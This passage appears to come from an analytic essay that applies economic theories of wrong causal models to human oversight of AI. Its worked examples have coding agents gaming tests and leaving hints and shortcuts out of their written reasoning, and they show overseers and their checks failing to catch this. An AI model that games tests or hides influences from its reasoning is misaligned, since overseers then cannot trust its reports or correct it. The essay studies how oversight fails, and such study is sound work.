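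The inferred effect also shrinks as hints become more common. With a quarter of hints mentioned, the overseer would infer an effect of about 14 points if one question in ten had a hint, and about 2 points if nine in ten did. When an influence is almost always present and rarely mentioned, its effects look like the system's ordinary behaviour, so an overseer with this graph would be worst at noticing the most widespread influences.

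An overseer who asked the system the same questions with and without the hint would find the full 60-point difference. But someone who believes in the chain has no reason to run that test, because they think they can already see the hint's effect in the reasoning.

### A missing variable

An overseer might also leave a variable out of the graph altogether. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, use the example of a marketer who makes cold calls, meaning calls to people who haven't asked for them. The calls inform customers about the product, which raises sales, but they also hurt the firm's reputation, which lowers sales. In simple cases the effect of calling is a sum over these two channels:

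true effect = (calls → information) × (information → sales) + (calls → reputation) × (reputation → sales)

The marketer doesn't think about reputation. If they always make the calls, they treat the first product as the whole effect and overestimate how much sales would drop if they stopped.

An overseer could make the same mistake about automatic tests. Suppose that strict tests make a coding agent more careful, so that it makes ordinary mistakes on 20% of tasks, compared with 40% under lenient tests. But strict tests are also harder to pass honestly, and the agent games them on 25% of tasks, compared with 5% for lenient tests. The chance of a harmful outcome is 5%, plus 50 points if there is an ordinary mistake and 40 points if the agent games the tests. Strict tests then have this effect:

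(−0.20 × 0.50) + (0.20 × 0.40) = −0.10 + 0.08 = −0.02

They reduce harmful outcomes by 2 points. An overseer who always uses strict tests and never thinks about gaming sees only the first term and believes in a reduction of 10 points:

| | Strict tests | Lenient tests |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful outcomes | 25% | 27% |
| Rate that the overseer expects | 25% | 35% |

The overseer's beliefs are exactly right except about the alternative to the tests they use. If strict tests raised gaming by 30 points instead of 20, they would do more harm than good, but the overseer would still believe they caused a 10-point reduction.

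Varying the tests hardly helps an overseer who keeps the same graph. If they used strict tests on half the tasks, the apparent reduction would be 9.6 points. They could then find the true effect in their records by directly comparing harmful outcomes under strict and lenient tests. But someone with this graph sees no need for that comparison, as Schumacher and Thysen say of the marketer. They pool the data from both kinds of test when they estimate how the middle variable affects the outcome. The overseers in the suppression and hint examples make the same mistake.

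Omitting a variable can also make a useful measure look worthless. Schumacher and Thysen describe how inventory control in a factory raises productivity by reducing the time workers spend on materials they don't need. A manager unaware of this chain may see no benefit. Schumacher and Thysen cite a study of large Indian textile factories whose managers didn't recognise the value of such practices until after substantial consulting, when the practices had proved effective. By analogy, an overseer might drop a safeguard that prevents a failure they have never thought of.

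Schumacher and Thysen suggest two situations in which managers are likely to overrate the work they direct. A company may promote a technical expert to manage people whose jobs the expert doesn't fully understand, or subordinates may not tell their manager about their problems. Someone who supervises an AI agent in an unfamiliar subject, or who relies on the agent's own reports, is in a similar position, although Schumacher and Thysen don't discuss AI.

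They also show that an employer can gain from an employee's mistake. Because the marketer overrates the calls, the firm can use weaker financial incentives to keep the marketer calling. Likewise, an organisation that wants its overseers to follow a particular procedure might have little reason to correct them if they overestimate how well it works.

### Accurate forecasts from a wrong graph

An overseer can be wrong about what causes failures and still be right about how often they happen. In the suppression example, the overseer expects shortcuts on 11.1% of the tasks with suppression and 28.9% of those without, which averages to the true rate of 20%. In the hint example, the overseer expects the system to answer B on 44.3% of questions with a hint and 35.7% of those without, which averages to the true rate of 40%. Both overseers' causal models are chains, which are perfect graphs, and Spiegler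 proved that perfect graphs can't lead to forecasts that are wrong on average.

The overseer with two reviewers has no such guarantee, because this overseer bases each forecast on two verdicts without realizing that they are connected. The overseer's average forecast is right in the example only because half of the code is faulty. If 10% were faulty, the overseer would be 64% sure of a fault when both reviewers reported one, but the true chance would be 31%. Averaged over all the code, the overseer would expect faults in 17% of it instead of 10%.

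An organisation that tested its overseers by asking them to forecast the failure rate would therefore miss some of the most serious errors. An overseer who always suppresses mentions of shortcuts would correctly forecast a rate of 20%, and nothing in their daily experience would contradict it. Their mistake would appear only if someone asked them for the failure rate without suppression. They would answer 36%, but the true rate would still be 20%.

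Predicting the effects of interventions is a more demanding test. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that a person needs exactly the true graph to predict the effects of every possible intervention correctly, whatever the data. An overseer needs less, because they can intervene on only a few variables and care about only a few outcomes. But they need to be right about the effects of the actions open to them, and a record of accurate forecasts isn't enough to show that they are.

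### Predicting an omission and predicting its consequences

All of these calculations began with a wrong graph chosen for the purpose. The theory predicts what follows from a given omission, but not which omission a person will make.

The choice of graph can matter more than anything else in the calculation. Given the same 800 questions, an overseer who draws an arrow from the hint straight to the answer will infer the full 60-point effect, one who routes the hint through the reasoning will infer 9 points, and one who doesn't connect the hint to anything will infer no effect. We need to know which graph the overseer holds to predict which of these they will infer.

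The theory can still predict some cases of neglect. The overseer in the hint example includes hints in their graph but gives them a seventh of their real weight, because the graph is missing the arrow between the hint and the answer. The strict-tests example instead assumes the neglect by leaving gaming out of the overseer's graph, so the calculation only shows how much that neglect distorts their view of strict tests.

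The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest what evidence about a real overseer's graph might look like. Developers who treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did may believe that whatever influenced the work also appears in the plan, as the overseer in the hint example believes about written reasoning. If so, the theory predicts that they will underrate influences the agent leaves out of its plans, and will miss the most when those influences are common. But the researchers asked how developers review an agent's work, not what they think makes it fail. Even a complete description of these developers' graphs wouldn't explain why they left out one arrow and not another.

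## The case that people adopt the most hopeful narrative

Overseers might leave an arrow out of their graph because they don't like what it implies. Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, built a theory of political disagreement on this idea. They define a narrative as a causal graph that someone offers to explain how actions lead to outcomes. People fit the narrative they accept to accurate long-run data, as the dieter does. But they choose among several narratives and adopt the most hopeful one, while the dieter has only one graph.

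If overseers do the same, they will neglect a failure mechanism when admitting it would make the future look worse or commit them to demanding work. This is an inference, since Eliaz and Spiegler write about politics. It would explain why someone holds one wrong graph and not another, which the fixed-graph theory does not explain.

### How narratives compete

In the theory, each narrative comes with a policy, meaning a proposal for how often to take some action. The public judges the two together by what they promise:

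promise = d × P_G(good outcome | action) + (1 − d) × P_G(good outcome | no action) − C(d − d*)

Here d is how often the policy takes the action, and P_G is the belief that comes from fitting the narrative's graph G. People's ideal policy, d*, is the one they would follow if they thought the action had no effect on the outcome, and C is the utility they lose by departing from it.

An equilibrium must meet two conditions. First, each pairing of narrative and policy that people support must lead them to expect a result at least as good as any other available pairing would, given how often they have taken the action in the past. Second, that past frequency must equal the average of the policies they support. The second condition matters because people's behaviour affects what they believe, as it does for the dieter.

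Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the action really has no effect on the outcome. Anyone who understood this would stick to the ideal policy, so people depart from it only when they believe a false narrative.

Eliaz and Spiegler (2018), the working-paper version, give an example from foreign policy. A country can take a tough or a soft line toward a hostile regime, which has a 50% chance of collapsing either way. Nationalism in the rival country is strong only when the line is tough and the regime survives. Two narratives make use of nationalism:

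policy → nationalism → collapse

policy → collapse ← nationalism

The chain treats nationalism as a lever. It implies that a tough line stirs up nationalism, which props up the regime, so it favours a soft line. The collider treats weak nationalism as an opportunity that arises independently and that a tough line can exploit. In equilibrium the country takes a tough line about 59% of the time, and the narratives imply these chances of collapse:

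| | Tough line | Soft line |
|---|---|---|
| Lever narrative | 35% | 71% |
| Opportunity narrative | 71% | 35% |
| Truth | 50% | 50% |

Both narratives rely on accurate figures. For instance, the regime has always collapsed when the line was tough and nationalism was weak, and nationalism is weak 71% of the time overall. Under the opportunity narrative, a tough line therefore has a 71% chance of success. But nationalism is weak only 50% of the time when the line is tough, and the narrative leaves this out because it has no arrow from policy to nationalism.

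Neither narrative can fully replace the other. As the tough line becomes more common, people expect a worse outcome under the opportunity narrative and a better one under the lever narrative, so some switch to the lever narrative. The public may be permanently divided, or it may swing between the two narratives over time.

The data that support each narrative also refute the other. The lever narrative draws attention to a correlation between policy and nationalism that wouldn't exist if the opportunity narrative were true. Eliaz and Spiegler suggest that people who noticed the conflict might distrust both narratives, or decide that all narratives are wrong and keep the one that comforts them.

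### Which false narratives succeed

Suppose a narrator can choose any single middle variable for a chain. Eliaz and Spiegler show that the best choice is a variable that looks good whenever the outcome is good or people have taken the favoured action. If good outcomes occur with probability μ and people take the action with frequency α, the chain then implies that the action leads to a good outcome with probability

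μ / (μ + α(1 − μ))

For example, supporters of trade restrictions might talk about imports from China. Imports are low both when there are restrictions and when manufacturing employment is high, even if technology is what really drives employment. Supporters of free trade would choose a different variable, such as industrial exports.

The dieter's blood chemical fits this description exactly, since its level is normal whenever the dieter is healthy or has taken the supplement. So does the written reasoning in the suppression example, which contains no mention of shortcuts whenever the agent doesn't take one or the overseer suppresses mentions of them. The overseer who credits suppression with an 18-point reduction in shortcuts therefore has the most flattering causal chain possible with one middle variable. If the theory holds for overseers, they will be drawn to measures that look good both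 when the system behaves well and when someone applies the favoured remedy.

A chain is a perfect graph, so it gives people the correct average outcome under their present policy and can only mislead them by overstating the benefits of a change. Eliaz and Spiegler concentrate on perfect graphs because people could easily notice if a narrative was wrong about the present. They show that for any narrative with a perfect graph, a chain with no more variables can make a policy look equally good, though it may need different variables.

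They also prove that if narrators can find variables that let them oversell a change in either direction, the public will always split between exactly two policies, one on each side of the ideal. If everyone followed the ideal policy, every perfect narrative would describe its results correctly. But some other narrative would predict better results from a small change, and a small departure from the ideal does almost no harm.

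An action can look more likely to succeed under an opportunity narrative than under a chain. If good outcomes occur half the time and people take the action half the time, the best chain gives the action a 67% chance of success and the best opportunity narrative gives it 75%. When people lose little by departing from the ideal and nobody rules out opportunity narratives, people adopt them, which pushes policy to extremes.

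### Why checking undermines the case for checking

A true narrative can also have trouble gaining support. Ambuehl and colleagues explain this with masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. When most people wear masks and cases are low, the narrative that masks do nothing is attractive because it implies that cases will stay low even if people stop wearing them. When few people wear masks and cases are high, the true narrative is more attractive because it implies that wearing masks would bring cases down.

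The same logic applies to a constructed example of oversight. An AI system causes an incident on 30% of tasks if nobody checks its work and on 10% if somebody does. A check costs 0.05 of an incident. One narrative is that checks work, which is true. The other is that the system is safe anyway, so the incident rate will stay at its recent average whether or not anyone checks. The losses below are in incidents per task, including the cost of checking:

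| Tasks checked | Average incident rate | Loss if "checks work" and we check | Loss if "safe anyway" and we don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 15% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The false narrative gains as checking spreads, because it takes credit for the incidents that checks prevent. The two narratives promise the same when overseers check 75% of tasks. Above that level hopeful overseers give up checking, and below it they take it up again. The general formula is

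share of tasks checked = 1 − (cost of a check / incidents it prevents) = 1 − 0.05 / 0.20 = 75%

Hopeful overseers therefore lose an average of 0.1875 incidents per task, a quarter more than the 0.15 they would lose if they checked everything.

An overseer with a fixed causal graph in which checks do nothing would never check. The hopeful theory predicts that overseers will instead stop checking after good results, because they take those results as a reason to drop the checks that produced them. Comparing checked and unchecked tasks would show them that checks matter. But overseers who check every task have no unchecked tasks to compare, and this is when the false narrative is most attractive.

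### Narratives that win because they fit

In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) assume that people adopt whichever account best explains the data they have already seen. In their theory, a persuader can't change the data but can propose an account of it. The account is a set of probabilities and needn't be a causal graph.

Imagine that an agent fails its first three tasks and completes the next seven. The overseer starts with no idea of its failure rate and considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. They could interpret the record in at least three ways:

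| Account | Chance of exactly this record | Failure rate the overseer now expects |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate has been constant | 1 in 1,320 | 33% |
| The agent was bound to fail until an update after the third task | 1 in 8 | 11% |
| The first three tasks were impossible and the rest were trivial | Certain | 50% |

A developer who wanted the overseer to relax would blame the early failures on the old version and credit the update for the later successes. This account fits the record 165 times better than a constant failure rate does, even if the rate was constant and the failures came first by chance. Blaming the tasks fits best of all, but it makes the record uninformative, so the overseer's beliefs would not change.

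Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that persuaders face this trade-off in general, because accounts that fit the data better change beliefs less. Competition between persuaders therefore tends to leave beliefs close to where they were before people saw the data. People may still be misled after hearing the true account, since it can fit the data badly. In the working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) note that people often adopt a wrong model for this reason.

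Barron and Fries tested this kind of persuasion in an experiment that Ambuehl and colleagues describe. Subjects saw ten data points and another person's claim about when the process generating the data had changed. The claims influenced subjects' predictions even when subjects knew the other person had an incentive to mislead them. Charles and Kendall also found that a narrative supplied by someone else can shift people's choices.

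The two theories imply different strategies for a developer who supplies the narrative, though neither pair of economists discusses AI. If overseers adopt the most hopeful narrative, the developer should promise safety without effort, and a long, clear record of incidents won't stop overseers from believing it. If overseers adopt the narrative that fits best, the developer's narrative has to match the record, and the developer has the most choice when the record is short or messy. Given a long record of checked and unchecked tasks, overseers would then adopt "checks work" over "safe anyway", however many tasks people had checked.

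Schwartzstein and Sunderam also find that a persuader with several audiences does better by sending each a private message. Requiring a developer to give all its customers the same account would therefore limit how much it could persuade them through fit. This requirement would do little against a hopeful narrative if the customers all hoped for the same thing.

Jain (2023), in *Informing agents amidst biased narratives*, finds that full disclosure can backfire when a well-meaning party provides data and a biased narrator interprets it. An auditor who published everything about an AI system might face the same problem if the system's developer were free to explain the results.

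### An experiment on choosing between models

Ambuehl and Thysen (2025), in *Choice with Competing Models*, tested whether people follow the model that predicts the best outcome. Their laboratory experiment at the University of Zurich had 414 subjects, who in each round chose between two advisors recommending different investments. Each advisor had a causal model of how the investment, the subject's bonus and two coloured counters affected one another. A video explained the models in ordinary language and showed their graphs.

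Ambuehl and Thysen fitted both models to data from the true one. Each advisor then predicted what the subject would earn by following the advisor's own recommendation and by following the rival's. Subjects knew that these predictions were worthless if the advisor's model was wrong.

Subjects could test the models with 18 charts. Six showed the correlation between two variables, and 12 showed it with a third variable held fixed. The instructions didn't explain how to connect a causal model to a chart. One of the two advisors was right in 14 of the rounds. In four others both were wrong, so ruling out one didn't prove the other right. Ambuehl and Thysen designed the rounds so that each way of deciding would produce a different pattern of choices, which let them estimate how many subjects used each one.

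About 60% of the subjects consistently rejected wrong models by comparing them with the data. Another 24% could detect some kinds of error but not others, and 17.5% made no consistent use of the data. Even the best group seems to have chosen at random in about one in five rounds, which made them wrong about one time in ten.

Subjects opened the chart of investment against bonus in only 26% of rounds, although they could have used it to estimate the best investment directly. Instead, they worked out where the two models' predictions differed and checked those correlations. The median subject opened only four charts.

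This is a problem for both the fixed-graph theory and the hopeful one. Like the dieter, these subjects seldom compared their action with its outcome, but they tested their graph in other ways, which the dieter did not do. An overseer with the same skill could reject the chain in the suppression example with a single chart, because unmentioned shortcuts occur only when suppression is on, which is inconsistent with the chain. However, the subjects were judging other people's models and could open the relevant charts with one click. They may be less critical of a model they have built themselves.

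Only 3.8% of subjects chose hopefully, by following the advisor who promised the most. Another 18.3% chose cautiously, either by protecting themselves against the worst outcome or by investing as little as possible, and 17.5% chose at random when the data didn't determine their choice.

### Ability or motivation

Tripling the stakes, to as much as $90 in some cases, didn't improve subjects' choices. In the introduction to their draft, Ambuehl and Thysen conclude that subjects who missed errors lacked motivation, but in the results section they say that these subjects lacked ability, as do Ambuehl and colleagues in their 2026 survey.

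The comparison of high and low stakes suggests that subjects failed for lack of ability rather than lack of effort. If the effort hadn't been worth it to them, more should have succeeded when success paid three times as much. The estimated share who consistently rejected wrong models was lower with high stakes (57%) than with low stakes (65%), though the difference is within the margin of error. Subjects also had to spend at least 75 minutes in the laboratory, so they had little reason to rush. Those with the highest scores on a test of cognitive reflection chose the right model about 27 percentage points more often than those with the lowest.

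But higher stakes may also fail to motivate people who don't want to try. In online pilot studies, more than 80% of subjects never opened a chart, apparently because they were hurrying to finish, and higher stakes made no difference either. Overseers who can test a causal model may still not bother, even when mistakes have serious consequences.

### When there are no data to check

Eliaz and Spiegler could reply that people in public debates rarely have 18 accurate charts to consult. Ambuehl and Thysen examined this situation in a second part of the experiment. They withheld the models and the data and told subjects only that one of the two advisors was right. About a third of the subjects chose the advisor who promised more.

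Many of these choices seem to have been mistakes. In the high-stakes version, following the bolder advisor paid about 72 francs if that advisor was right and 18 if not. Following the safer advisor paid 48 or 42. The display grouped these figures by who was making the prediction:

| | "If you follow me" | "If you follow the other advisor" |
|---|---|---|
| Bolder advisor | 72 | 42 |
| Safer advisor | 48 | 18 |

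The bolder advisor's figures are higher in both columns. To see the risk, a subject has to realise that the 18 in the safer advisor's row is what they will get if they follow the bolder advisor and the safer one is right. When the display grouped the figures by choice instead, fewer than 10% of subjects took the bolder option. In another test, one option had the higher payoff in both the best case and the worst case. Almost everyone chose it when the figures were grouped by choice, but about a quarter did not when they were grouped by advisor.

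This helps Eliaz and Spiegler, because their theory needs people to adopt the narrative that promises most, and people who do so by mistake will produce the same pattern. The confusing display is also the more realistic one, since advisors naturally talk about what their own model predicts. For example, a developer will usually tell customers what happens if its safety claims are true, and leave them to work out what happens if the claims are false.

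Hopeful choices may also be more common outside universities. In earlier experiments with a different design, Ambuehl and Thysen (2024, *Choosing between Causal Interpretations*) estimated that about 15% of students chose the model with the highest promise, compared with over 40% of a general US sample. Close to 40% of the students always identified the right model, but only 5% of the US sample did. The advisors in these experiments didn't predict what would happen if subjects followed a rival advisor, which may have made high promises more tempting.

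Another possible reply is that people lose less by being hopeful in politics than in the laboratory. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that individuals have little influence over public policy, so they lose almost nothing by believing what they like. The subjects in Zurich bore the consequences of their own mistakes. An overseer's decision to skip a check has real effects, but the harm may fall on somebody else, in which case the overseer could also lose little by being hopeful.

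### Beliefs about prevention during the pandemic

Evidence from the pandemic supports the hopeful theory. In *Competing Narratives in Action*, Angrisani, Samek and Serrano-Padial found that Americans' belief in behaviour meant to prevent infection rose and fell with the epidemic. Another version of this research, *Competing Narratives and Belief Cycles* (2023), reports that changes in perceived risk and exposure to conflicting information led people to switch back and forth between thinking that prevention works and thinking it doesn't.

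This is hard to explain if people simply learn from evidence, because they should then settle on the truth. But we would expect it if people adopt the most hopeful narrative, and that narrative is "prevention works" when infections are high and "prevention is pointless" when they are low. A model based on Eliaz and Spiegler's theory, in which people differ from one another and believe partly what they want to, fits the data well. Angrisani and colleagues also find that false narratives raise infection rates.

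As Ambuehl and Thysen note, field data can't rule out many other explanations. For example, a wave of infections brings news coverage and official advice, which might change people's minds even if nobody cared how hopeful a narrative was. The laboratory evidence is a better guide to how people choose between models, though we can learn more from the pandemic evidence about what they do when they have no charts and the subject frightens them.

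### Hopeful and cautious overseers together

The checking example shows how much the mix of hopeful and cautious people could matter. Assume that an organisation records only its average incident rate, so overseers can't compare checked and unchecked tasks. A cautious overseer considers the worst that could happen under either narrative. If they don't check, the worst case is that checks would have worked, for a loss of 0.30. If they do check, the worst case is that checking makes no difference, so they suffer the average incident rate and pay for the check as well. With a share q of tasks checked, that loss is

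0.30 − 0.20q + 0.05

This is below 0.30 only if people already check more than 25% of tasks. Cautious overseers therefore check when enough others do. If all overseers were cautious, checking would spread to every task or stop entirely, depending on how common it was at the start.

Adding hopeful overseers changes the result. In the part of the experiment without data, about a third of subjects adopted the narrative that promised the most, and the rest were cautious. If overseers divide in the same way and each handles an equal share of tasks, checking always settles at 75%, just as it would if everyone were hopeful. When checking is rare, the hopeful third start checking, which is enough to lead the cautious majority to check too. When nearly everyone checks, some of the hopeful overseers stop.

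If only 10% of overseers were hopeful, as when the display grouped payoffs by choice, the share who check could settle at either 90% or 10%. At 10%, only the hopeful overseers would check, and the cautious ones would neglect the system's failures because they feared wasting effort on a useless check.

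## The case that attention and learning explain neglect

An overseer may neglect a failure mechanism because they have never kept track of it. Most developers would probably agree, if asked, that an agent could pass its tests by editing them. But a developer who has never noticed how often an agent does this can't learn how much harm it causes. On this view, neglect depends less on the arrows people would draw in a causal graph than on what they pay attention to and how they learn from it.

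### Settling on the closest model

*Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) describes people who learn sensibly but consider too few possibilities. Each person starts with a set of models, each of which assigns a probability to every result of every action. The models needn't be causal graphs, and the true one may not be among them. As the person updates their beliefs on new data by Bayes' rule, they become convinced of whichever model in the set is closest to the truth.

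Esponda and Pouzo measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each possible result, divide its true probability by its probability under the model, and take the logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms, weighted by the true probabilities. It is zero if the model is exactly right, and large if things that often happen are almost impossible under the model. For a person who takes action x with frequency σ(x), the divergence of model θ is

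K(σ, θ) = Σₓ σ(x) Σᵧ Q(y | x) ln [Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

Here Q(y | x) is the true probability of result y after action x, and Q_θ(y | x) is its probability under the model. The full version also averages over any information the person has before acting.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent fails on 25% of tasks, but its overseer thinks the failure rate must be either 5% or 50%. The divergence is 0.225 for the 5% model and 0.131 for the 50% model, so the 50% model is closer by this measure, although 5% is nearer to 25% in percentage points. After 25 failures in 100 tasks, an overseer who began with no preference between the two would favour 50% by about 12,000 to 1.

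In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, everything a person does looks best to them given their beliefs. Those beliefs put all their weight on the model or models closest to the truth, judged by the data that the person's pattern of action produces. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if people's behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. Since the formula weights each action by how often the person takes it, actions they never take don't affect which model is closest. An overseer who checks every task can therefore believe anything about unchecked tasks that their set of models allows.

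Ambuehl and colleagues point out that Spiegler's personal equilibrium is a special case. In it, the person's set contains every model that fits their graph, whatever the strengths of its arrows, and they find the closest one by estimating those strengths from observed frequencies. The dieter's belief that they are healthy on 80% of days with the supplement and 40% without it comes from the closest model with no direct arrow from supplement to illness.

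### Errors about strength

People can also draw every arrow correctly but assume the wrong strength for one of them. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, an instructor praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are unrelated, and the instructor's comments have no effect. But the instructor assumes that the second performance will match the first, apart from chance and the effect of the comments.

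If the instructor criticises every below-average performance and praises the rest, the criticised students improve by an average of 0.8 standard deviations and the praised ones get worse by the same amount. The instructor concludes that criticism works and starts criticising some good performances too. If the instructor had instead estimated from the data how well the first performance predicts the second, they would have found that neither praise nor criticism has any effect. Similarly, an overseer who rewrites an agent's instructions after every bad week may credit the new instructions with a recovery that would have happened anyway.

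Some errors of this kind are harmless. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a worker pays a progressive tax. If they think the tax is a fixed percentage of income, they will mistake their average rate for the rate on their next dollar and work too hard. If they instead think it is a fixed percentage of income plus a fixed amount, which can be negative, they will still be wrong about the tax but will work the right amount.

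Ambuehl and colleagues report that Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) used false assumptions about strength to explain misdirected learning, in which experience leads people away from the truth. A constructed example shows how this could happen to an overseer. Suppose that they delegate a share s of their work to an agent, and that the result is worth

overseer's contribution + (agent's quality × s) − s²/2

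The overseer's contribution and the agent's quality are both 1, so the overseer should delegate everything. But they overrate their own instructions and are certain that their contribution is 1.24. When they delegate everything, the result is worth 1.5 instead of the 1.74 they would expect from an agent of quality 1, so they lower their estimate of the agent's quality to 0.76. They then delegate 76% of the work, are disappointed again, and lower the estimate to 0.68. They eventually settle on delegating 60% to an agent whose quality they put at 0.6, and the result is worth 1.42. The overseer's causal graph isn't missing any arrows, yet they neglect their own poor instructions as a cause of the disappointing results.

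### How attention can hide a cause

*Selective Attention and Learning* (Schwartzstein, 2014) adds that people may notice only what they already consider relevant. In this theory, a person repeatedly predicts an outcome from two variables. They always record the first, but they record the second only if they think there is a high enough chance that it matters. The busier they are, the higher that chance has to seem.

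If people don't record the second variable, they can't recall it later, and they don't try to infer what it was. Its value is missing from their memory of every occasion, so they never see the outcome change with it. They therefore have no reason to revise their opinion that the variable is unimportant, and they go on ignoring it.

The first variable may then get credit that belongs to the second. Schwartzstein (2009), the working-paper version, gives the example of a student who meets people in these proportions:

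| | At work | At leisure |
|---|---|---|
| Professors | 25% | 10% |
| Other people | 25% | 40% |

Everyone is friendly at leisure and unfriendly at work. A student who never records the setting will find professors friendly in 29% of meetings and other people in 62%. The student will become certain that occupation affects friendliness, although it has no effect.

The student's false belief still has to match the averages they record, so they couldn't keep believing that professors are almost never friendly. In the long run, the student makes the same predictions as someone whose fixed graph leaves out the setting. But the student would learn the truth if they started recording the setting.

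In a version of the theory where people are busier at some times than at others, they eventually learn. They learn faster when what they see is harder to explain without the missing variable. Even a large error can last a long time if what they see is easy to explain without that variable.

Schwartzstein cites an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues that shows how being busy can affect what people learn. Participants watched silent clips of a visibly anxious woman. The researchers told half of them that some of the topics she was discussing were anxiety-provoking, and the other half that all the topics were mundane. Participants with no other task took the topics into account when they predicted how anxious she would be in future, but those who had to perform another mental task at the same time didn't.

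### The seaweed farmers

Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, tested the theory on seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers cut pieces of seaweed, called pods, from their last harvest, tie them to lines in shallow water, and harvest the new crop after about five weeks. Those in the study had farmed seaweed for an average of 18 years.

In a survey of 489 farmers, 86% couldn't say how large their pods were, and 87% wouldn't guess the best size. Yet almost all could give the distance between their lines and had an opinion about the best distance between pods. The theory implies they should be worse at choosing pod size than at choosing distances.

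The researchers ran trials with 117 randomly chosen farmers on the farmers' own plots. For 65 farmers, the researchers sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large. For the other 52, they tried a wider range of weights and compared spacings of 15 and 20 centimetres. Each trial had about 300 pods.

In the first group, the typical farmer could expect to earn 7% more by always using the best of their own three sizes instead of their average size. In the second group, the expected gain from the best size was 38%. These figures are predictions that assume unchanged prices and methods. The researchers didn't measure later incomes. A spacing of 15 centimetres was best for 80% of farmers, and most already used it.

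The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial pods, so they saw all the data. When the researchers returned, they found no significant change in the farmers' methods or pod sizes compared with a control group. They then gave each farmer a table of results from the farmer's own plot, showing which pod size had earned the most. Two months later, the share of farmers who reported changing their technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to the control group, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier, compared with an average of 106 grams at the start.

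The farmers had data on the effects of pod size all along but never looked at it. They cut their pods without attending to size, so pod weights within a single plot varied by about a third of the average, which in effect gave each farmer an experiment on pod size every season.

The evidence that the summary changed pod size is fairly weak. The 7-gram increase is significant only at the 10% level, and it is not significant even at that level when the researchers control for fixed differences between farmers. However, pod size changed significantly more after the summary than after the trial alone. The researchers also talked each farmer through the table, so some farmers may have just followed advice. But only about 10% had said beforehand that they would change their methods because the government or a charity recommended it, compared with about 40% who would do so because of results from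 other plots.

The fixed-graph theory does not easily explain this result. A farmer whose graph had no arrow from pod size to yield, and who never revised it, would have ignored the table as well as the trial.

### Whether feedback corrects a wrong model

The farmers had to remember pod sizes for weeks before they could connect them with yields. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) gave subjects a much easier learning task. In each of 200 rounds, a computer picked one of 100 projects, 15 of them successes and 85 failures, and produced a test result that was right 80% of the time. Subjects estimated the chance of success given a positive result and given a negative one. At the end of each round they saw whether the project was a success, and a record of all past rounds stayed on the screen.

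After a positive result the correct answer is 41%, because most projects are failures and some of them test positive. Many people answer 80%, an error known as base-rate neglect. The researchers told half of the 128 subjects how many projects were successes and how reliable the test was. The others had only the feedback to go on. Those who knew less ended up closer to the truth:

| Average estimate after a positive result | First round | Round 200 |
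|---|---|---|
| Subjects who knew the figures | 64% | 54% |
| Subjects who didn't | 60% | 46% |

More than half of the subjects who knew the figures began by ignoring the base rate completely, and these subjects account for the difference between the groups. They thought they had worked out the answer, so they had little reason to study the feedback. In another version, where subjects could lock in their answers and stop watching, only half of those who knew the figures watched more than 20 rounds, compared with 94% of those who didn't.

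Two small changes removed most of the error. When the researchers told subjects after the first round that their answer was wrong, the average final estimate fell to 43%. When they instead showed a running table of how often projects had succeeded after each result, it fell to 44%. From these and other comparisons, Esponda and colleagues conclude that overconfidence and inattention contributed about equally to the gap between the groups. They also found that people learned better from feedback on a voting problem when a more complicated description made them less sure of their first answer.

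People may correct an answer without correcting the model behind it. When the researchers changed the number of successes and the reliability of the test and told everyone the new figures, subjects who had known the original figures did better than the rest, so some had learned more than the answer to the original problem. But many still neglected the base rate. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) studied subjects who had learned from feedback to raise their estimates after a positive signal and lower them after a negative one. Only half kept doing so when the figures changed.

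Base-rate neglect is a mistake in combining probabilities and needn't involve a wrong causal graph. Still, these subjects had better conditions for learning than most overseers have, because they found out the truth at the end of every round and nothing they did affected the data.

### When people discover the error

Surprising data alone may not lead people to give up a wrong model. Suppose an overseer considers only failure rates of 5% and 50%, and the AI fails 25 of 100 tasks. If the rate were 50%, the chance of 25 or fewer failures would be less than one in three million. Yet this record makes the overseer more confident in 50%, because it is even less likely at 5%. They would discover their mistake only if they thought of a third possibility that explained the record much better.

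They must also have recorded the facts that distinguish the two explanations. The dieter may see no point in remembering supplements and health together. Esponda and colleagues cite theories in which such mistakes persist even when paying attention takes almost no effort, because people misjudge what they could learn from feedback. Selective attention supports the fixed-graph theory's assumption that people don't test their graphs, at least until someone points them to the right comparison.

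The subjects in Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment had this help, because the charts already listed every variable. Overseers who have to choose what to record and assemble the comparison themselves would probably do worse.

### Which failure mechanisms overseers would miss

Hanna and colleagues suggest several reasons people overlook some variables more than others. They don't discuss AI, so applying their suggestions to overseers is an inference.

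People neglect some variables partly because those variables leave no trace by the time the outcome is known. At harvest, a farmer can still see the distance between pods, but not how big the pods were when they went into the water. Similarly, an overseer can inspect an agent's finished code but may not see that the agent misread a file or guessed what a request meant. We should therefore expect overseers to neglect causes of failure that occur early in a task and leave no visible mark on the finished work.

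Experience with an older technology can also mislead people. Hanna and colleagues give the example of farmers in northern India who replaced their bullocks with tractors. The farmers didn't clean the air filters or change the oil filters, and in cold weather they put blankets over the hoods, which can make the engines overheat. Bullocks have no filters and need protection from the cold. Similarly, someone who has spent years reviewing human-written code may have learned that programmers seldom alter tests to make bad code pass, and so may not check whether an agent has done it.

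Complexity makes it likelier that people will overlook something. Suppose that a system has N variables, each of which matters with probability p, and that an overseer recognises the importance of each one that matters with probability q. The chance that they overlook at least one important variable is

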